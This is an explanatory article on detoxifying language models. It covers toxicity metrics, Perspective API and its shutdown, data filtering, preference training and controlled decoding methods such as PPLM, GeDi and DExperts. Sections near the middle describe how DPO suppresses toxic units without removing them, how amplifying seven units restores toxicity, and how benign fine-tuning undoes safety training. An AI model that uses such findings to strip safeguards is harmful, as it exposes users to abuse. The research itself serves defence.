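# Reducing toxic output from language models: data filtering, controlled decoding and fine-tuning

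## What counts as toxic output, and how is it measured?

Language models learn to continue a text, one small piece at a time, from enormous collections of web writing. Some of that writing is abusive, so the models can produce insults, slurs and threats, sometimes after a harmless opening. Detoxification methods make a model less likely to write such text. Developers can filter the data before training, train the model further on better examples or human ratings, or leave the model unchanged and alter its choice of words while it writes. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2022, on models far weaker than today's. Most researchers measured success with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google that shuts down on 31 December 2026.

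### How a model picks the next word

The small pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 3 from a token's logit divides its exponential by about 20. Several detoxification methods do little more than lower logits in this way.

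The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and starts again. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt yields a different continuation each time. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, often 0.9. In the example, the top two tokens add up to 0.91, so the third is excluded.

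The logits depend on the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. Loss is the average of −log p over the correct tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The pretraining objective doesn't distinguish toxic text from any other text, so if the training text contains insults, a model that predicts them well has a lower loss.

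### A disputed definition

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Most research on language models has adopted this definition, but it doesn't specify who "someone" is.

People differ widely in what they judge toxic, even when given the same definition. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five experienced annotators Perspective's one-sentence definition and the same 1,000 tweets directed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103. In the survey reported in *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some respect on 85% of the comments.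 Even when they all considered a comment toxic, they could disagree on whether it was a threat or an insult.

The part of the definition about making people leave has its own critics. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, and research on Twitter that found larger reply trees under toxic conversations than under civil ones. Abuse keeps some readers engaged even though it drives others away. The published definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the classifier's training labels follow a looser rule. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, quote the labellers' instructions, under which a comment qualified if it was rude "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave.

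Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2021) noted that toxicity excludes harms from distributional bias, meaning skews that appear only across many outputs. If a model writes a hundred short stories and makes every cleaner a woman from the same country, no single story is insulting. Toxicity measures miss politely worded stereotypes for a similar reason, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate that a reader can recognise only with background knowledge. A fall in measured toxicity therefore means less recognisable rudeness and abuse, but it isn't evidence about stereotypes.

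### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. According to Rieder and Skop, crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers saw each comment, without the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. It then trained neural networks to predict the label from the words. Perspective gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and separate scores for attributes such as threat, insult and profanity.

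The score represents how likely a reader is to perceive the text as toxic, not how severe it is. A score of 0.9 means greater certainty than a score of 0.6. "You're an idiot" could well score higher than a quietly worded death threat, because almost every reader would recognise the insult as rude and some would miss the threat.

It is less clear whether a score of 0.9 also means that nine readers in ten would find the text toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, read the scores as literal probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because Jigsaw had adjusted them to an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, that resembles no real body of text. In such a collection, for example, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the text is toxic. Where only one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds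 are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence yields odds of 7 to 27, or a probability of about 0.2.

Vidgen and colleagues found much the same on their election tweets, where a tweet scoring near 0.7 had about a 0.2 probability of being called toxic by most annotators. Perspective was better at ranking tweets, scoring a random toxic tweet above a random non-toxic one about nine times in ten. The scores therefore show fairly well which of two texts is more likely to offend, but they are poor for estimating how common abuse is, even before accounting for the classifier's tendency to overrate text that uses some dialects or mentions minorities.

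### RealToxicityPrompts

To test language models with this classifier, Gehman and colleagues built a set of prompts for the models to continue. They used Perspective to score sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare, so they sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut every sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored the halves separately. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of at least 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The prompts average about 12 tokens.

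A prompt labelled "non-toxic" can still come from a toxic sentence. Half of the full sentences sampled scored 0.5 or more, but only about a fifth of the prompts did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts are the beginnings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic. The non-toxic prompts are therefore a harder test than a random sample of harmless text would be.

Each model then generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. The models ranged from GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, to the much larger GPT-3. They included CTRL, whose style users can set with a control code, here either for web links or for Wikipedia.

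| Model, without detoxification | Expected maximum toxicity: toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (links) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The rows differ surprisingly little. GPT-3 had far more weights than GPT-2 but did no better, and even the Wikipedia setting produced toxic text when given a bad prompt. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's ratings with their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, so the classifier was somewhat less reliable on the machine-written text it was used to score.

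They then looked for the source of the toxicity in the training data. Perspective rated 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as toxic, and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training data, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been shared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

### Why the worst of 25 looks so bad

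Much of the gap between a few percent of toxic documents and a toxicity probability of 48% comes from the metric. Suppose a model generates 25 continuations for each of two invented prompts, "The neighbours came round to" and "The new manager turned out to be". For the first, 24 continuations score below 0.2 and one scores 0.80. For the second, the highest score is 0.44. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.80 and 0.44, which is 0.62. Toxicity probability is 0.5 because one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation, even though only one of the 50 continuations was toxic. If 20 of the first prompt's continuations had been toxic, with the highest still scoring 0.80, both metrics would be the same.

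If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

With p at 2.6%, this comes to 48%, which is GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts. Its 88% on toxic prompts corresponds to a p of only about 8%. But p varies between prompts. Some produce toxic text nearly every time, and additional toxic samples from such a prompt don't raise the metric, so reaching the same total requires a higher average rate. The 2.6% is therefore only a lower bound on GPT-2's true average.

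The other metric, expected maximum toxicity, depends just as much on the number of continuations sampled. With no prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100.

The metrics also make improvements look smaller. On the same simple assumptions, a method that halved the rate on toxic prompts, from 8% to 4%, would lower toxicity probability only from 0.88 to about 0.64. A company that serves millions of replies has good reason to track the worst case, since rare failures will happen. Estimating how often a single reply will be abusive requires the toxic fraction, which is the share of continuations that score as toxic. Later benchmarks report this measure as well.

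### The field as it stood in March 2021

Once researchers had a common test, they could compare remedies, which the machine-learning researcher Lilian Weng surveyed in "Reducing Toxicity in Language Models", a blog post of March 2021. Weng first described a scheme that classifies text by whether it is offensive, whether it has a target, and whether the target is a person, a group or something else. The post then covered two ways to collect data. Experts, crowd workers or professional moderators can label examples by hand, or researchers can use a small labelled set to build a much larger one. In one example of the second approach, researchers ranked Reddit communities by their share of words from a list of about 800, took likely offensive examples from the top and harmless ones from the bottom, and trained a classifier on them.

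Weng's discussion of detection covers Perspective API and classifiers that developers retrain on abusive text people wrote to be misclassified as safe. A language model can also detect toxic text. Developers ask it whether a passage contains a particular kind of toxicity, such as a threat, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

Detoxification filled the rest of the post:

- Blocklists stop the model from choosing certain words, though harmless words can still add up to an abusive sentence.
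- Prompt-based methods describe the unwanted quality to the model in words, note which tokens become likelier, and suppress those.
- Style transfer rewrites an offensive sentence as a civil one. This is really a neighbouring task, since it edits a text and leaves the model as it was.
- Controllable generation steers the model towards a chosen attribute, through further training or during decoding. Gehman and colleagues had already compared several such methods on GPT-2.
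- System-level safeguards surround a chatbot with classifiers that check both the user's message and the reply, and that substitute a stock answer or change the subject when something looks unsafe.

The survey predates two of the best-known approaches. DExperts, which steers a model using two smaller models, one fine-tuned on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text, appeared that May. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on a score fitted to people's preferences) into wide use, followed in 2022.

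### A measuring instrument that changed, and its closure

Weng criticized one prompt-based method for being evaluated only with Perspective API, a weakness shared by much of the field. A more serious problem than the classifier's bias was that Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without announcing every change.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts through the service again (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number scored as toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were corrections. Some prompts scored as toxic in 2020 were innocent, such as one about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, whose score fell from 0.87 to 0.01.

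Even when new toxicity scores are better than old ones, mixing the two makes comparisons misleading. UDDIA, a decoding method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts and got 0.236. Anyone who copied old figures for rival methods and scored a new method afresh could have reported a gain of that size even if the new method was no better. Rescoring also changed rankings on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then covered 37 models. It altered the toxic fraction of 13 models and led to 24 changes of rank, with one OpenAI model rising from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text they compare, which is possible only while the scoring service is running.

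Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. Nobody will be able to recompute or check the scores in those papers after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues consider benchmarks built on Perspective permanently irreproducible.

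A published archive preserves Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It provides a baseline for old material, but it can't be used to score text that a model writes in 2027, after Perspective has closed. To compare a new detoxification method with earlier ones, its developers will have to find the earlier models' outputs and score both old and new text with another classifier.

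For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and fixed versions. They see problems with the current substitutes. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name.

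## How far can cleaner data and further training reduce toxicity?

Developers can first act on toxicity when they choose the pretraining text. A classifier scores every document for toxicity, and the developers drop those above a chosen threshold and train the model on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more abuse, but also more text that most readers would accept.

### Filtering the pretraining text

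In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each to compare ways of choosing data. They trained some of these models on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that scored above various Perspective toxicity thresholds. Heavier filtering reduced toxic generation but made the models worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the best recognisers on every test.

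Question answering also got worse. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed 2% of C4 and performance barely changed. At 0.5 it removed 24% of the data and performance fell by 2.0%, and at 0.3 it removed 39% and performance fell by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues point out that the smaller amount of data might explain the decline, but their other experiments suggest that the kind of text also matters. When they removed 27% of C4 for being unlike Wikipedia, books and other reference text, question answering improved by 1.2%, although the models became more toxic.

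Books show why toxicity and quality are hard to separate. In the Pile, another public collection, books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored well for quality. Leaving them out removed 7% of the data and lowered a combined measure of toxic generation by 6.2%, but it also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%.

Losing the ability to recognize toxicity matters most for chatbots. Xu and colleagues objected in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) that a model trained without examples of abuse can't respond to it well. Longpre and colleagues didn't test replies to abusive users, but their results support this objection, since a model that can't identify a threat is unlikely to respond to it sensibly.

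### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people now use models that have had further training, so the toxicity of a freshly pretrained model matters less than how easily developers can reduce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether including toxic text in pretraining could make it easier to reduce toxicity later. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make mixtures that were between 0% and 25% 4chan posts. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, twice on each mixture.

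The argument for training on some toxic text is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. A concept that is rare in the training text tends to overlap more with others, so pushing the model away from it also damages those concepts. More toxic examples should give toxicity a direction of its own. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxicity slightly better after training that included 4chan text.

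The table compares clean data with the 10% mixture, which gave the best results under steering. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minority groups. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: clean data | 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | 10% 4chan | Loss: clean data | 10% 4chan |
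|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

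Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments it was less toxic, but stronger steering also damaged it more. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering (loss 2.85) with the clean model under strong steering (loss 2.88), because their losses are similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference-training result is more convincing, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half at almost the same loss. These are small models, though, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

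### Rewriting toxic text

Developers could also keep a toxic document's content and rewrite its language. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model with 3 billion weights rewrite a collection of hate speech. They fine-tuned a smaller model on the original hate speech. At each step of the rewriting, they compared the two models' token probabilities and lowered the larger model's logits for the tokens that were most probable under the smaller model relative to the larger one. They generated several rewrites of each text and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

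They then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten collection. The toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on prompts about the kinds of groups the collection covered. On prompts about disability, which it didn't cover, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Fine-tuning on text that the larger model had rewritten from instructions alone, with no change to its logits, lowered the probability for covered groups only to 0.48.

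The treated models wrote less varied text, and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for Llama 2 7B. Shao and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the models, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. They started with models already trained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained only on rewritten text from the start.

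### Continuing training on chosen text

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) avoids the expense of pretraining a large model again for every new filter by continuing to train a finished model. Gehman and colleagues tried a version of this on GPT-2. They scored about 7.5 million web documents with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2%, and continued GPT-2's ordinary next-token training on those 150,000 documents. This raises the probability of the words in civil documents and so makes the alternatives less likely, but it doesn't mark toxic text as wrong.

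Attribute conditioning keeps the toxic examples but labels them. Developers put a tag such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" before each training text, according to its score, so that the model learns which words tend to follow each tag. The software then places the non-toxic tag before each user's prompt. Developers can also add such tags during pretraining. When Li and colleagues tried this with their clean data, using a sentence as the tag, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

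Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, tested further training on models of up to 530 billion weights, three times as many as GPT-3. They compared DAPT with a variant in which the model writes its own training text. The model first generated documents without a prompt. The researchers took the least toxic documents, cut each in half, and had the model write new continuations from the first halves. They then fine-tuned the model on the less toxic half of the 100,000 results.

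| Weights | Toxicity probability: untreated | After DAPT | After self-generated text | Perplexity: untreated | After self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.2 | 14.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.3 | 7.9 |

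The untreated models differed in size but had all learned from the same text and were about equally toxic, which suggests that toxicity depends much more on the data than on size. Fine-tuning on self-generated text reduced toxicity more than DAPT did, with a third as many documents. Wang and colleagues think this is because a model's own text covers what it is most likely to write, so the training targets those outputs. Text that people had labelled non-toxic worked less well than either. Fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter model on such comments raised its toxicity probability from 59% to 61%, perhaps because the comments were still ruder on average than the generated documents.

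Larger models were harder to change. The researchers trained the largest one with smaller adjustments at each step, which may explain part of its weak result, but the smaller models show the same trend. Training the largest model for five passes through the data instead of three lowered its toxicity to 39%, but raised its perplexity to 9.6 and cut its average accuracy on nine language tasks from 64.6% to 58.8%. Adapters, which are small extra layers that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged, lowered toxicity almost as much, to 41%, and did less harm to performance, with a perplexity of 7.2 and an accuracy of 63.3%.

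Training on self-generated text lowered human toxicity ratings less than it lowered Perspective scores. On a sample of 300 prompts, the average human rating of the largest model's worst continuations fell from 0.42 to 0.38, while the Perspective score fell from 0.57 to 0.46. The training text was selected using Perspective, so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier.

### Training on human preferences

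Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the toxicity classifier with people's judgements of whole answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The procedure has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers fine-tune the model on these demonstrations.
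2. The model generates several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank them.
3. The developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, to predict the rankings. It estimates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so a lead of one point means 73%.
4. In policy optimisation, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

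Training on human rankings reduces toxicity only as far as the people ranking the answers mark it down, and they also reward answers that do what the user asked. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion, a much bigger change than the one in toxicity. According to Wang and colleagues, InstructGPT produced 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. That figure combines the effects of the training and the instruction, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use, and it doesn't measure how the model responds when a user asks for abuse.

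Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that needs no reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with the loss

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). P is the new model's probability for the preferred answer divided by the original model's, N is the same ratio for the rejected answer, and β is a constant that developers choose. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a civil answer and halves that of a toxic one, the loss with β at 0.1 falls to 0.63.

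### Does training remove toxicity or hide it?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of a medium-sized GPT-2 before and after DPO. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with one ordinary and one deliberately toxic continuation in each pair. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

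Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of units, each of which can add a fixed vector to the model's internal state. A unit adds its vector strongly when the state matches the unit's trigger, and some of these vectors make swear words more likely. DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the internal state away from the units' triggers, so the model used the toxic vectors less. When Lee and colleagues made the triggers of just seven units ten times stronger, toxicity returned to 0.458 and perplexity did not change. The experiment covers one small model, but it offers a plausible reason why people can undo safety training so easily.

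Deleting the toxic vectors does little to reduce toxicity. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, switched off the 500 most toxic vectors and lowered toxicity by 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The remaining vectors can combine to produce the same effect, and a vector that looks harmless can promote swear words when the model subtracts it instead of adding it.

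GLOSS reduces toxicity by removing whole directions from a model's weights. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds the directions in which the model's internal activity differs most between the two kinds of sentence. It keeps the directions that favour words on a list of swear words and merges them into a small set shared by all layers. It then removes those directions from the weights that write to the model's internal state. For example, if the toxic direction were the first of two axes, a weight vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

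Removing the chosen directions from Qwen3-14B lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.469 to 0.214 and raised perplexity from 9.7 to 10.1. DPO lowered toxicity only to 0.292. Removing random directions left it at 0.473, so the choice of direction mattered. Still, almost half the original score remained, and the swear-word list may make the method better at reducing crude language than polite contempt. Having the model check its own answers did nearly as well, at 0.242, without changing any weights.

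### Later fine-tuning can bring toxicity back

Google, Microsoft and Meta published toxicity rates for Gemma, Phi-3 and Llama 2 in their technical reports. Anyone can download these models and train them further, after which the published rates may no longer apply. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) measured the change. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell fine-tuned six models for one pass over Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They tested the models on 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of them chosen for severe toxicity, and counted the outputs that a hate-speech classifier flagged.

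| Model | Before the developer's instruction tuning | As released for chat | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of how to respond to requests, had lowered toxicity in all four models that allow the comparison. Further training on the Dolly dataset reversed most of that reduction in three of them, and Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than it was before its developers' tuning. Only Llama 2 showed no clear change after the Dolly training, and it had started with the highest toxicity rate of the released models.

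A toxicity filter on the fine-tuning data offers little protection here, because the harmful examples look harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes this point about safety training in general. The damage seems to depend on how unfamiliar the new answers are to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions from the Dolly dataset. The model lost far less of its safety training when it had written the answers itself than when the answers came from Dolly.

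Fraser and colleagues measured safety mainly with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, in which hate speech is one of four broad areas. Fine-tuning on the original answers always made the models comply more often, but the rate varied by chance, from 73% to 82% among copies of the Llama model that differed only in their random training seed. The researchers then used Perspective to score the replies to hate-speech requests. Toxicity rose clearly in a Mistral model but changed much less in the Llama model, which sometimes agreed to write something hateful and then produced harmless text. A test that counts only refusals would treat those replies as failures and would not distinguish a mild insult from a vicious one.

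## How can a model be steered away from toxic text while it writes?

Developers can also steer a model without changing its weights by intervening each time it chooses a token. This method, called controlled decoding, needs little or no training, and developers can adjust its strength for each request, but it adds computation to every reply.

### Blocking words and drawing again

The simplest method is to block a list of words by setting the probability of each to zero and rescaling the other probabilities. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a public list of profanity and slurs. With the list, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 43% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 48% without it. Threats and contemptuous remarks can be made without any listed word, and a longer list would also block words with innocent uses.

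Developers can instead have the model write several continuations, score them with a toxicity classifier and keep the least toxic. If each of k continuations independently has probability p of being toxic, all k are toxic with probability pᵏ. When p is 8%, writing two continuations reduces the risk to 0.6%, but when p is 95%, ten continuations are still all toxic 60% of the time. This method can only select from what the model already tends to write, so it works worst on the prompts most likely to produce toxic text.

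Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, found the same limit when they selected samples for sentiment and topic. Picking the best of several GPT-2 samples raised the share with the requested sentiment from 19% to 42%. The share on a requested topic, which GPT-2 seldom reached by chance, rose only from 11% to 16%. Resampling also multiplies the computation needed, and the continuation that the classifier rates least toxic may be one it has scored wrongly.

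### PPLM: adjusting the model's internal state

Dathathri and colleagues' own method, PPLM, changes what the model is likely to write. As GPT-2 processes a text, it stores numbers for every earlier token and consults them when it predicts the next one. PPLM adjusts these stored numbers, H, with the help of a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. The classifier has about 1,000 weights per attribute, while the GPT-2 model in their experiments has 345 million. For each new token, the procedure is as follows:

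1. GPT-2 processes the text, and the classifier estimates the probability that it has the wanted attribute, here being non-toxic.
2. The software computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to H would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. It adds a step in that direction to a correction, ΔH: ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ. Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, α sets the step size, and γ sets how strongly to scale down long gradients.
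3. A penalty pulls the correction back if the new predictions move far from the original ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. Without such a restraint, the text soon becomes unnatural while still satisfying the classifier.
4. After three to ten such steps, GPT-2 predicts the next token from H + ΔH. The software blends this prediction with the original one and draws a token.

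Dathathri and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on comments released by Jigsaw. PPLM reduced the share of toxic samples from 63.6% to 4.6% when GPT-2 was prompted with strings optimised to make it write racist output. Results on ordinary one-word prompts were less consistent. The share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

Steering can make the text less fluent. When Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to control sentiment, human fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, though choosing the best of several steered samples raised them to 3.29. PPLM is also very slow because it repeatedly calculates gradients. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest GPT-2 took 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM and 0.06 seconds without it.

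### GeDi: classifying every candidate token at once

A classifier could avoid gradients by scoring each candidate for the next token, but an ordinary one would have to process the text separately for each of 20,000 or more candidates. Krause and colleagues needed only two passes, because they used a small language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned it on comments with a toxic or non-toxic label in front, much as in attribute conditioning, and added a second training objective that rewarded it for identifying the label correctly. The small model then predicts the next token once under each label. If both labels are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

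P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

where "text" includes the candidate token. Suppose the text so far fits both labels equally well, and the small model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.01 under the non-toxic label and 0.04 under the toxic one. The probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with "idiot" is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. If "visitor" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, its result is 0.6. GeDi then reweights the main model's predictions:

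new probability ∝ main model's probability × P(non-toxic | text)^ω

When ω is 2, the multipliers are 0.04 for "idiot" and 0.36 for "visitor", so the probability of "visitor" relative to "idiot" rises ninefold. In practice, GeDi uses a much larger ω, but it also averages the evidence over the length of the text, which weakens the effect. It also filters out candidates that are especially likely to lead to toxic text.

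Krause and colleagues used GeDi, with a guide model of 345 million weights, to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. People rated 100 samples from each system. The average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and the average linguistic quality rating rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Generation with GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 60% longer than without it. The software always picked the most probable token in these tests, so the ratings don't show how GeDi affects quality when the model samples at random.

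### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three language models without calculating any class probabilities. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step, all three models process the same text, and the software combines their logits:

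new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "idiot", "person" and "visitor", and α is 2, the value Liu and colleagues used. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | idiot | person | visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Base probability | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −2.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
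| Multiplied by α | −4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New logit | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Exponential of new logit | 0.14 | 7.39 | 4.48 |
| New probability | 1.1% | 62% | 37% |

The new exponentials add up to 12.01, so the probability of "idiot" is now 0.135 / 12.01, or 1.1%. With α at 1, it would have fallen only to about 10%.

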